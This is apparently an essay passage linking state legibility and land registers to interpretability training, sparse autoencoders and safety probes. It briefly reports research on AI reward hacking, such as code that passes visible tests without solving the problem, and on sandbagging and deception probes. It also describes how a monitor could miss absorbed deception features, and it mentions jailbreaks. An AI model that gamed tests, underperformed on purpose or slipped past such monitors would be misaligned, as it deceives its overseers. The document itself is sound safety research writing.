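*No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) combined international statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile and found that states with accurate information raise revenue more effectively. Okunogbe (2025), in *Becoming Legible to the State*, adds that knowing who owes a tax is not enough without enforcement. Several international studies also link better records to better public services. Degrave points out that such comparisons can rarely separate the effect of the records from that of other reforms. Napoleon's land survey, for example, began in the same decade as a national civil code and regular censuses. Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the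 Digital Age*, looked directly at schools and clinics in government databases and reported, as a preliminary finding, that "not much" happens when one of them becomes legible.

The most favourable result for land registers has the same problem. D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2021) traced when 159 countries introduced registers over the past thousand years, and found that introducing them substantially raised modern income per person. Degrave found no such growth within France. Registers may have benefits, such as a national land market, that comparing neighbouring districts misses. Alternatively, countries that made registers may have grown richer for other reasons.

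Research on land titles in poorer countries is closer to a direct test. *The Impact of Land Property Rights Interventions on Investment and Agricultural Productivity* (Lawry, Samii and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 quantitative studies of farmers whose individual rights had gained formal recognition. On average, the value of their output per unit of land rose by about 40%, and their income or consumption by about 15%. They also became about five percentage points more likely to make a long-term investment. The income gain was fairly consistent, but the gains in productivity and investment varied so much that a new programme might well produce none. The few studies that measured credit found no consistent increase, although economists had hoped that farmers would borrow against their titles.

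Productivity gains were significantly smaller in Africa. Lawry and colleagues suggest that customary tenure there already gave most farmers secure use of their land, so a land title added little security for many of them. African farmers in the studies were also poorer and less able to pay for improvements, which could also explain the smaller gains, and the data were not sufficient to separate the two explanations.

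These averages describe only the people who received titles. None of the quantitative studies measured displacement, and Lawry and colleagues warn that new owners might crowd out neighbours without recognised rights, which would make the programmes look better than they were. In the invented village, such a study would include the Hadis but not the family with the goats. Nine qualitative studies in the same review had a wider scope, and some found that people were displaced or that women lost rights. In Rwanda, formal recognition of land ownership improved for married women whose marriages the state had already recorded in a certificate, but not clearly for women in general.

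Scientific agriculture produced much larger gains. Beginning in the 1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, together with fertiliser and irrigation, and the extra grain saved millions from hunger. Breeders had designed these crops for whole regions, with little regard for local custom. The changes also polluted water and led to the loss of local crop varieties. Still, anyone strongly suspicious of standard solutions would have had reason to oppose these crops, which were among the most useful innovations of the twentieth century.

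### Whether Scott chose only failures

Scott openly chose failures as his cases in *Seeing Like a State: How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. Critics object that a collection of failures cannot show what caused them. Someone who studied only collapsed bridges might find that engineers had designed every one, but that would not show whether engineers make bridges less safe.

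The objection is weaker against Scott's claim that a full disaster needs four things: simplification, an overconfident ideology, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. Studying disasters is a sensible way to check whether all four were present. The objection is much stronger against Scott's explanation that the plans failed because they ignored local knowledge. Successful schemes ignored a good deal of local knowledge too, and only a comparison with them could show how much ignoring it matters. Scott had drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a vast American development project under an elected government, but cut it to shorten the book. That chapter would have helped to show what happens when planners have similar ambitions but less power. Scott does say that such plans could lead to reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organised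 citizens.

Lawry and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing studies for their methods, not their results. Their mixed findings are therefore a better guide than Scott's cases to what usually happens when a government formalises land rights, at least for the people who receive them.

### Why some changes did more harm than others

The most harmful changes removed an older system while people still depended on it. The metric system was less disruptive, although it was compulsory in courts, schools and contracts. Ordinary people in France kept using the old units for decades, and often marked them on their metre sticks. Cultivators in colonial India had no such overlap, because the new titles replaced their rights in law. Brasília did not replace an existing neighbourhood, and anyone free to return to Rio still had its streets.

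It also mattered whether people could refuse or protest. A farmer could try a new variety of wheat on one field and go back to the old one if it did badly, but Soviet peasants could not leave a collective farm so easily, and millions died in the famine that followed collectivisation. Brasília's squatters won land and services partly because politicians wanted their votes. But protest does not always protect the weak. The nobles and clergy who stopped a national land survey of France in 1679 were defending their tax exemptions, and the landowners who gained influence over Napoleon's survey after 1821 made it less useful for taxing land fairly.

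Failures are easier to correct when they appear early. Farmers can spot bad seed at the first harvest, while a soil problem in a spruce plantation might take most of a century to appear. But early signs help only if they reach someone who can change the plan. In the invented village, the family with the goats would notice the missing pasture in the first dry season. The tax office would still have a complete register and full payment for plot 17, so its records would give no sign of the problem.

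## Why a system can lose what its measures do not see

An employer, like the tax office in the invented village, often records only part of what goes on, and economists have a formal model of the problem this causes. A related calculation applies to neural networks, although they are not paid wages and the mathematics is different.

### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests covered only basic skills.

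In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking. The school can measure only basic skills, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for test results. Teachers do some of both kinds of work without a bonus, since most people don't mind working up to a point. If the tests are exact, the best bonus for each extra hour's worth of results is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is what the school gains from one more hour on basic skills, B₂ is what it gains from one more hour on thinking, and d is the number of hours teachers take from thinking for each hour they add to basic skills. Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 10, an hour on thinking is worth 8, and each added hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking. The best bonus is then 10 − 4 = 6. If an hour on thinking were worth 24, the formula would give −2, a fine for good results. Teachers could avoid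 the fine by letting scores drop on purpose, so the school would do best to pay no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured qualities, a fixed fee is best, because with any bonus for speed the contractor would put all their effort into working fast.

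The harm occurs only if the two tasks compete. If preparing students for the test also makes it easier to teach them to think, d is negative and the bonus helps with both. Timber and grazing competed in the German forests. Features can also compete for a network's units, though a network with many spare units might not lose much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied the idea to an AI system whose instructions cover only some of the things people care about. All of these things draw on the same limited resources. If the system settles into a final state, everything the instructions omit ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted item were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources for something in its instructions, and get a higher score.

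Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. It can produce advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and community well-being, but the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. If no amount can fall below zero and the platform pursues only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. That is a loss if it started with 5 of everything, a total of 20, but a gain if it started with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 5 each of the others, a total of 12. Because the total can rise even when everything unmeasured is lost, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further conditions to prove that people end up worse off.

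Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. Their main proof relies on the strong assumption that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so work on a measured quality can never improve an unmeasured one. This excludes cases where, for example, a bonus for test scores also helps students learn to think.

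A description can also mention everything and still be wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only instructions that leave items out, and not simplified instructions that cover every item. Cross and colleagues find that some of these simplified instructions also lead to the worst possible outcome. In one of their simpler examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which allow four settings. The agent values three of the settings exactly as people do, but it gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so it will cause the crash if it always chooses the setting it values most.

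### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the popular saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower point that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: causal, extremal, regressional and adversarial.

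The causal variant fits legibility training best. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Among ordinary networks, a low loss probably goes with good handling of unusual inputs, because more data and longer training improve both, so a developer could reasonably treat the loss as a sign of general ability. But a readability penalty changes the network in a different way, and may damage the handling of unusual inputs while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The loss would then no longer be a good guide to general ability.

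Extremal failures come from pushing a measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. A developer who finds that slightly more readable networks work as well as ordinary ones has learned little about whether the most readable networks do too.

The regressional variant is mostly a matter of luck. If a developer trains a hundred networks and keeps the one with the best readability score, part of that network's lead is probably scoring error. When true readability and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a network that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in true readability. The developer gets less readability than expected but has not necessarily lost anything else.

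Adversarial failures need a second party with its own goals, such as the householders who avoided the French window tax. A network can produce a similar result without having goals. Training favours any easy way to improve the score, and some of these ways may raise the readability score without making the network easier to understand.

The harm depends on how far the measure and the true goal can drift apart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing the measure too far can be merely useless or can damage the goal, depending on how common very large gaps are. Damage is more likely when large gaps are rare but not extremely rare.

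### What a small penalty does to a trained network

A short calculation can predict how much is lost in an idealised network, which Goodhart's law does not do. Let w be the list of the network's weights and L(w) its training loss. Training has found the weights with the lowest L, so a tiny step in any direction barely changes L.

The developer now adds a penalty R(w) that grows as the network relies more on structure outside the chosen vocabulary. Training then minimises L(w) + λR(w), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let U(w) be how well the network does something useful that nobody measures.

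The calculation needs the slopes of R and U at the original weights, written ∇R and ∇U, which list how fast each quantity changes as each weight changes. It also needs the curvature matrix H, which describes how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from the minimum. For a small λ, it has three steps:

1. The penalty pushes the weights away from the old minimum until the loss pushes back equally hard. If the weights move by δ, this happens when Hδ = −λ∇R, so δ = −λH⁻¹∇R.
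2. The loss had no slope at the old minimum, so it rises only because of its curvature. The rise is ½δᵀHδ, which equals ½λ²∇RᵀH⁻¹∇R.
3. U usually does have a slope there, because nobody trained the network to maximise it. It changes by ∇Uᵀδ, which equals −λ∇UᵀH⁻¹∇R.

When λ is small, the loss rises in proportion to λ², while U changes in proportion to λ. A cautious developer who uses a tenth of the penalty therefore does about a tenth of the unseen damage, but sees only about a hundredth of the rise in loss. The penalty score R also improves in proportion to λ, so the developer sees a clear gain in readability and almost no rise in loss.

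The loss is this insensitive only because training has already minimised it. A test that the developer never trained on, such as a set of arithmetic problems, behaves like U and can change in proportion to λ. Running many different tests can therefore reveal damage that barely changes the training loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two weights. The weight x belongs to a feature in the developer's vocabulary, and y belongs to one outside it. The loss is

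L = ½(x − 1)² + ½c(y − 1)²

and it is lowest, at zero, when x and y are both 1. The number c is the curvature in the direction of y, so a small c means that errors in y add little to the loss. The useful but unmeasured function is simply U = y. This is an illustration and not a model of any real network.

The developer adds the penalty ½λy². It has no effect on x. The new value of y is where the two slopes cancel, c(y − 1) + λy = 0, which gives y = c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.01, the results are:

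| Curvature c | New value of U | Fall in U | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.00125 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.00005 |

The loss rises by 0.0004 both when c is 0.1 and when c is 0.001, but U falls by 9% in the first case and 91% in the second. A developer who looked only at the loss could not tell a slight weakening of the feature from its near removal. The loss never rises by more than λ/8, or 0.00125 here, and as c drops below 0.01, the rise gets smaller while U falls further.

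One can read c as the share of training examples that need y. If one example in ten needs it, the penalty adds about 0.004 to the loss on each of those examples, or 0.0004 on average across the set. If one in a thousand needs it, the penalty adds about 0.4 to each, but the average is still 0.0004. A developer who looked at those examples separately would easily see the damage.

Ordinary training methods have the same effect. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, derives the same fraction, c/(c + λ), for weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of a network's weights. It also covers a penalty on their absolute size, which would be λ|y| in the example. With λ = 0.01, this second penalty reduces y to 0.9 when c is 0.1, and to exactly zero when c is 0.001. The loss rises by 0.0005 in both cases. Penalties meant to leave a network with few connections can therefore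 delete connections that are rarely needed.

Even a mild penalty can change what a real network relies on, as a small medical example shows. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) describes a network that predicts how patients with a type of blood cancer will fare. Its developers penalised it for departing from a simpler model that used only age and LDH, an enzyme in the blood. A weak penalty was enough to make the network depend more on those two measurements, and the loss on test patients rose only gradually as the developers strengthened the penalty. Both measurements are established risk factors, so the change may well have been an improvement, and the experiment does not identify any useful ability that the network lost.

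### Why rarely needed structure is most exposed

The training loss is an average over all examples, so structure that few examples need has little influence on it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, explain how this applies to text that a language model has memorised. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in the weights along certain directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so each passage adds little to the average curvature along any one of them. Where many examples share a direction, their contributions add up and the curvature stays high. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, estimate that if only one example uses a direction, averaging divides the curvature along it by roughly the number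 of training examples.

Merullo and colleagues tested this by removing low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised passages word for word, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. It scored 95 to 106% as high as before on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86% as high on recalling facts without a source text and 66 to 74% as high on arithmetic. Its accuracy on the most common factual relations changed by a few points at most, while its accuracy on some of the least common, such as which chief executive runs which company, fell by 78%. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same correct steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

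This result supports the link between narrow use and low curvature, but the researchers deleted the directions rather than training the model to be more readable. The damage was also visible in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier, though only in some layers. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to its training set. The network could get these right only by memorising them. When they kept only about 45 of the most strongly curved directions in the first layer, the network stayed nearly as accurate on ordinary pictures but classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. They could not separate the two kinds of image this way in the last layer.

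In another experiment, they gave some ordinary pictures wrong labels, and how well the directions separated depended on which examples they used to calculate the curvature. Curvature therefore depends on the data as well as the network, and developers can change the data. In the worked example, raising the share of training examples that need y from one in a thousand to one in ten would cut the loss of U from 91% to 9%, but the developer would have to know which examples to add.

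Low curvature also makes a feature slow to learn. In the worked example, simple gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step down the slope of the loss, would take about a hundred times as long to learn y when c is 0.001 as when it is 0.1. Training might end before an ordinary network had learned the feature properly, and then the penalty would have less to remove.

### When the penalty does no harm

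Much of what a penalty removes may be useless or harmful. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Removing low-curvature directions cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. Bernstein and colleagues trained small networks, similar to language models, to solve a new problem from a few examples. The networks partly lost this skill as they memorised their training problems, and removing low-curvature directions from one layer recovered about half of the loss. In the formula, U rises if the penalty happens to move the weights in a direction that helps, and stays the same if it does not depend on the penalised structure.

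The formula is also accurate only when λ is small compared with the curvature. When c is 0.1, it predicts that U will fall by 10%, close to the true 9%. When c is 0.001, it predicts a fall of 1,000%, which is impossible, and a rise in loss of 0.05, which is more than a hundred times too high. The results in the table are still correct because they come from the exact solution for that simple loss. Real networks have no such solution, and researchers have found that most of their directions have almost no curvature. In a completely flat direction, H⁻¹ does not exist, and even the weakest penalty could remove a feature without raising the loss. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss then still has a slope, so it too can change in proportion to λ, and a rise in loss may be easier to notice.

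The network may also be able to perform the same function in another way. Suppose that U = y + z, where z is a third weight, and that the loss depends only on this sum. If the penalty applies only to y, training can lower y to zero and raise z to 1 without changing U or the loss. The network still performs the function, but a developer who examines only y will wrongly conclude that it does not.

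## What a dictionary of features leaves out

Reading a network after training avoids the damage that a penalty during training can do. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes the network's activations using a learned dictionary of features. The original network still contains whatever the dictionary misses, so researchers can compare the two and estimate how much the dictionary leaves out before anyone forces a network to use it.

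### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose the autoencoder for the two-unit colour network has learned the correct directions for red, green and blue as its three entries, and an input contains the full amount of red and 0.2 of the full amount of green. This input gives activations of (0.9, 0.17).

1. **Encode.** The autoencoder multiplies the activations by a set of weights for each entry and adds up the results. Red comes out at 0.9, and green and blue come out negative.
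2. **Keep a few entries.** It sets negative amounts to zero. Some designs also drop all but the largest few. Only red is left.
3. **Reconstruct.** It multiplies each entry's direction by its amount and adds them together, which gives 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0).
4. **Label.** A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a name.

The part of the activation x that the reconstruction x̂ leaves out is x − x̂, here (0, 0.17). The reconstruction accounts for 96% of the activation's squared length but none of the green.

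Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss that an autoencoder learns to minimise, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The z's are the amounts of the m entries. The first term penalises what is left over, and the second penalises long descriptions. An exact description of the example uses 1 of red and 0.2 of green, so with λ = 0.2 its loss is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. A description that uses only 0.9 of red has a loss of 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.21, which is lower even though the description omits green.

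Real feature dictionaries are far larger. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used about 512,000 entries to describe OpenAI's GPT-4o. The autoencoder kept 64 entries for each token, a word or piece of a word.

The loss does not depend on the labels. To score a label, researchers often ask a language model to predict from it how active the entry will be on new text. In research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that the average score can mislead, because a dictionary could contain many easily labelled entries for particular pairs of words while a few unreadable entries did all the reconstruction.

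### How much the reconstruction misses

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports typical figures for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The paper's dictionaries, with about 69 active entries per token, accounted for 77.6% of the variation in the model's activations. When the dictionaries' reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model kept 98.3% of its predictive performance on a standard score. The reconstructions therefore missed more than a fifth of the variation, with little effect on the average prediction. But average performance is a poor measure of whether the dictionaries capture structure that few predictions need.

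The part of an activation that a dictionary misses contains more than noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activation. Its size was even more predictable, and large dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

Some of the missing part is probably features that a larger dictionary would learn. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that reconstruction error falls steadily as researchers use more computing power. Engels and colleagues doubt that it would fall to zero. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that their formula could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. When they trained new autoencoders on that part alone, the entries were harder to interpret. This remaining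 error still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 units and combined about 20 features, and some features appeared far more often than others. Each of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, because rare features add little to the average reconstruction error.

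A dictionary can also mislead when its reconstruction is perfect. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, but the autoencoder can use one entry instead of two by building the animal direction into the "dog" entry. The "animal" entry is then active for cats and horses but not for dogs. Researchers call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a nested pair of features like this one, absorption lowers the penalty on long descriptions while keeping the reconstruction perfect.

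A concept can also split across several entries, none of which covers all of it. Because of splitting and absorption, an inactive entry does not prove that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A safety monitor that tracked only an entry labelled "deception" could miss any kind of deception that a narrower entry had absorbed.

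### Ten entries or one curve

Even accurate entries may leave out how the features fit together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives a sequence of numbered tokens and cannot see the layout, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. In one example, the limit was 50 characters and the line already had 42. With the space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model had to start a new line.

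The researchers used a dictionary of ten million entries, built with a method related to the sparse autoencoder, and found ten entries that track the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, and another from about 45 to 65. Other entries tracked the line width and the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the calculation, another entry made a line break more likely if the next word was too long to fit. In this description, the calculation is a chain of separate entries that activate or suppress one another.

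Gurnee and colleagues also found a simpler description. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages lay close to a single curve winding through six dimensions. The character count is a position along this curve, and the ten entries mark points on it. The line width has a similar curve. Components called attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the line width, meaning the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

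Both descriptions fit the same computation, and the ten entries reconstruct the curve closely. But a list of entries does not show that they are neighbours on a curve, and it replaces one rotation with many small interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", because the dictionary breaks the model into many pieces that a researcher must then reassemble. Someone planning a road would have similar trouble with a land register that listed every plot but not which plots were next to each other.

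Finding the curve took a lot of work, and the method is hard to apply unless researchers already know what quantity they are looking for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried without the dictionary and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities slightly different from those the model tracks. The dictionary's entries led them to the curve, so the dictionary was useful even though it was not the best final description.

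### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers expected a probe based on a few dictionary entries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

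The researchers trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The unfamiliar test used different collections of prompts, jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

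The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single dictionary entry did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activation x. The score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. The chance that a probe would rank an unfamiliar harmless prompt above a harmful one therefore rose from about 0.1% to between 4 and 5%. The reconstruction had lost information that helps to recognise harmful requests, and a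 test on familiar prompts would hardly have shown the loss.

A fall of this size can matter in practice. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a classifier already in use with an AUROC of 0.94. It caught 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a larger gap with a probe for reward hacking, in this case writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The dictionary's reconstruction contained only 26% of the probe's signal and missed the other 74%.

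Dictionaries have rarely given probes an advantage across many kinds of task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding dictionaries to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement on 113 datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer kind of dictionary on the same datasets and found it only marginally better than older ones.

Other comparisons are more favourable to dictionaries. Tillman and Mossing found that dictionary-based probes using each entry's highest value anywhere in the passage beat plain probes on tasks such as detecting harassment and violence. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this kind of advantage shrinks when the plain probe can also combine information from the whole passage.

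*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides the best evidence that the result depends on the model. Fomin trained probes to recognise malicious prompts and tested them on datasets not used in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain probe had an AUROC of 0.912 and the dictionary-based one 0.838. The plain probe read a later layer, but it was slightly more accurate when it read the dictionary's layer, so the difference in layer does not explain its lead. On Gemma-3-27B, the dictionary-based probe did better, classifying 76.2% of prompts correctly, compared with 68.3% for the plain one.

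Plain probes also have weaknesses that don't show up in Google DeepMind's near-perfect score. In Fomin's test on Llama, the plain probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar collection. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

Readable descriptions can help researchers find such weaknesses. Smith and colleagues noticed that an entry for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the plain probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without a dictionary.

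Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used readable descriptions to improve a probe trained to detect deception in role-play. They had a language model describe 100 directions in the activations and judge which were likely to apply to other kinds of deception, then kept the 19 best. On reports about insider trading, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, close to the 0.929 they reached when they used test examples to choose the directions. On sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. These directions came from a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder, but the result shows that a readable vocabulary can help a probe ignore misleading patterns.

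### Whether the labels name real things

A more basic objection is that the entries may not be concepts. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026) accuses researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. The essay compares sparse autoencoders to factor analysis, which early twentieth-century psychologists used to reduce many test scores to one number. They called this number general intelligence and used it to explain the same scores. But factor analysis will find a common factor in almost any collection of measurements, including unrelated ones.

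The essay mainly criticizes "Golden Gate Claude". Anthropic researchers found a dictionary entry that was active when their model processed text or images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the matching signal inside the model fixed and asked the model what it was, it answered that it was the bridge. The essay considers this a hand-picked success and objects that language models write most of the labels. In one example from other research, the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words".

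Korznikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence that labels can mislead than a few bad examples, which do not show how common bad labels are. They trained dictionaries on real activations while keeping parts of each dictionary at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A language model can therefore find convincing names for partly random entries, so a good label is weak evidence that the network uses the concept.

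The best reply is that researchers can experiment on a network in ways that psychologists could not experiment on general intelligence. They can change one internal quantity, run the same input again and see whether the output changes. To test the line-breaking curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average value for a different character count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting that part had a large effect on predictions only where a line break was due. The model's output therefore depends on the curve, so the curve is more than a pattern in the researchers' data.

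Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar test on dictionary entries. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and started from a probe that could distinguish true statements from false ones. Removing 16 entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed about 12% of answers, and removing 54 such entries changed 27%. Removing the 16 entries most closely aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random entries changed less than 1%. Some entries therefore affect the probe's output more than the model's answers.

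These tests still do not prove that the names are right. Tiwari and colleagues found that 86 of 90 changed answers had gone from "True" to "False", and that accuracy had fallen from 40% to 33%. Labelling those entries "honesty" would have misdescribed what they controlled.

A successful edit can also be misleading. In a standard test of causal editing, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by sending a signal along a route the model did not normally use. Researchers can therefore use causal tests to answer the claim that these patterns are only statistics, provided they compare the results with random entries. The tests are weaker evidence for the labels, which need separate tests on examples that could prove them wrong.

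### From a poor description to a penalty

A poor dictionary does not harm the network it describes. After Smith and colleagues fitted dictionaries to Gemma, the model worked as before, and a plain probe could still find the information the reconstruction had lost. Someone who relied on the dictionary might miss a harmful request, but they could replace the dictionary with a better one.

The danger is greater if developers train the network to match the dictionary, for example by penalising the average size of x − x̂. The network might then lose whatever the dictionary cannot express, possibly including the information that helped the plain probe recognise unfamiliar harmful prompts. It might also keep that information by passing it through existing entries, whose labels would no longer be accurate. None of these experiments trained a network this way, so they do not measure the risk. Rare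 features would probably be most at risk, because dictionaries are worst at recovering them and removing them would raise the average loss the least.

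## Training for readable units and sparse connections

Developers can also make a network more readable without building a dictionary of its features. They can change how its units compute, penalise units that are hard to read, or remove most of the connections between units. Researchers have tried all three and measured how well the resulting networks performed. The losses in performance ranged from almost nothing to half a network's accuracy, and most showed up in ordinary tests.

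### Softmax linear units

Most language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Many feed-forward units respond to several unrelated things. Shortly before the work on toy models of superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this mixing by changing the non-linear step in these layers. In their version, strongly active units suppress weaker ones:

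new value of unit i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

With four units, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single strong unit, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all of its value, but each value in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A feature therefore has more effect if it uses one unit than if it uses many.

On its own, this change made units much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers recovered the performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. This also undoes some of the suppression. For example, the new units turn (2, 2, 0, 0) into (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0), but layer normalisation turns either list into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that uses two units can therefore reach the next layer at full strength but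 look weak to anyone who, like the researchers, reads the units before normalisation.

With layer normalisation, models of up to 50 billion parameters (trained numbers, mostly weights) performed about as well as ordinary ones on most tests, though they did better at arithmetic and worse on trivia questions. To measure readability, some of the researchers examined 60 units per model for a minute or two each, without knowing whether the model was an ordinary one. They marked a unit as interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of units were interpretable, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in its ordinary counterpart.

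The new units helped the researchers understand layers that had made little sense to them before. In the early layers, for example, they found three units that respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

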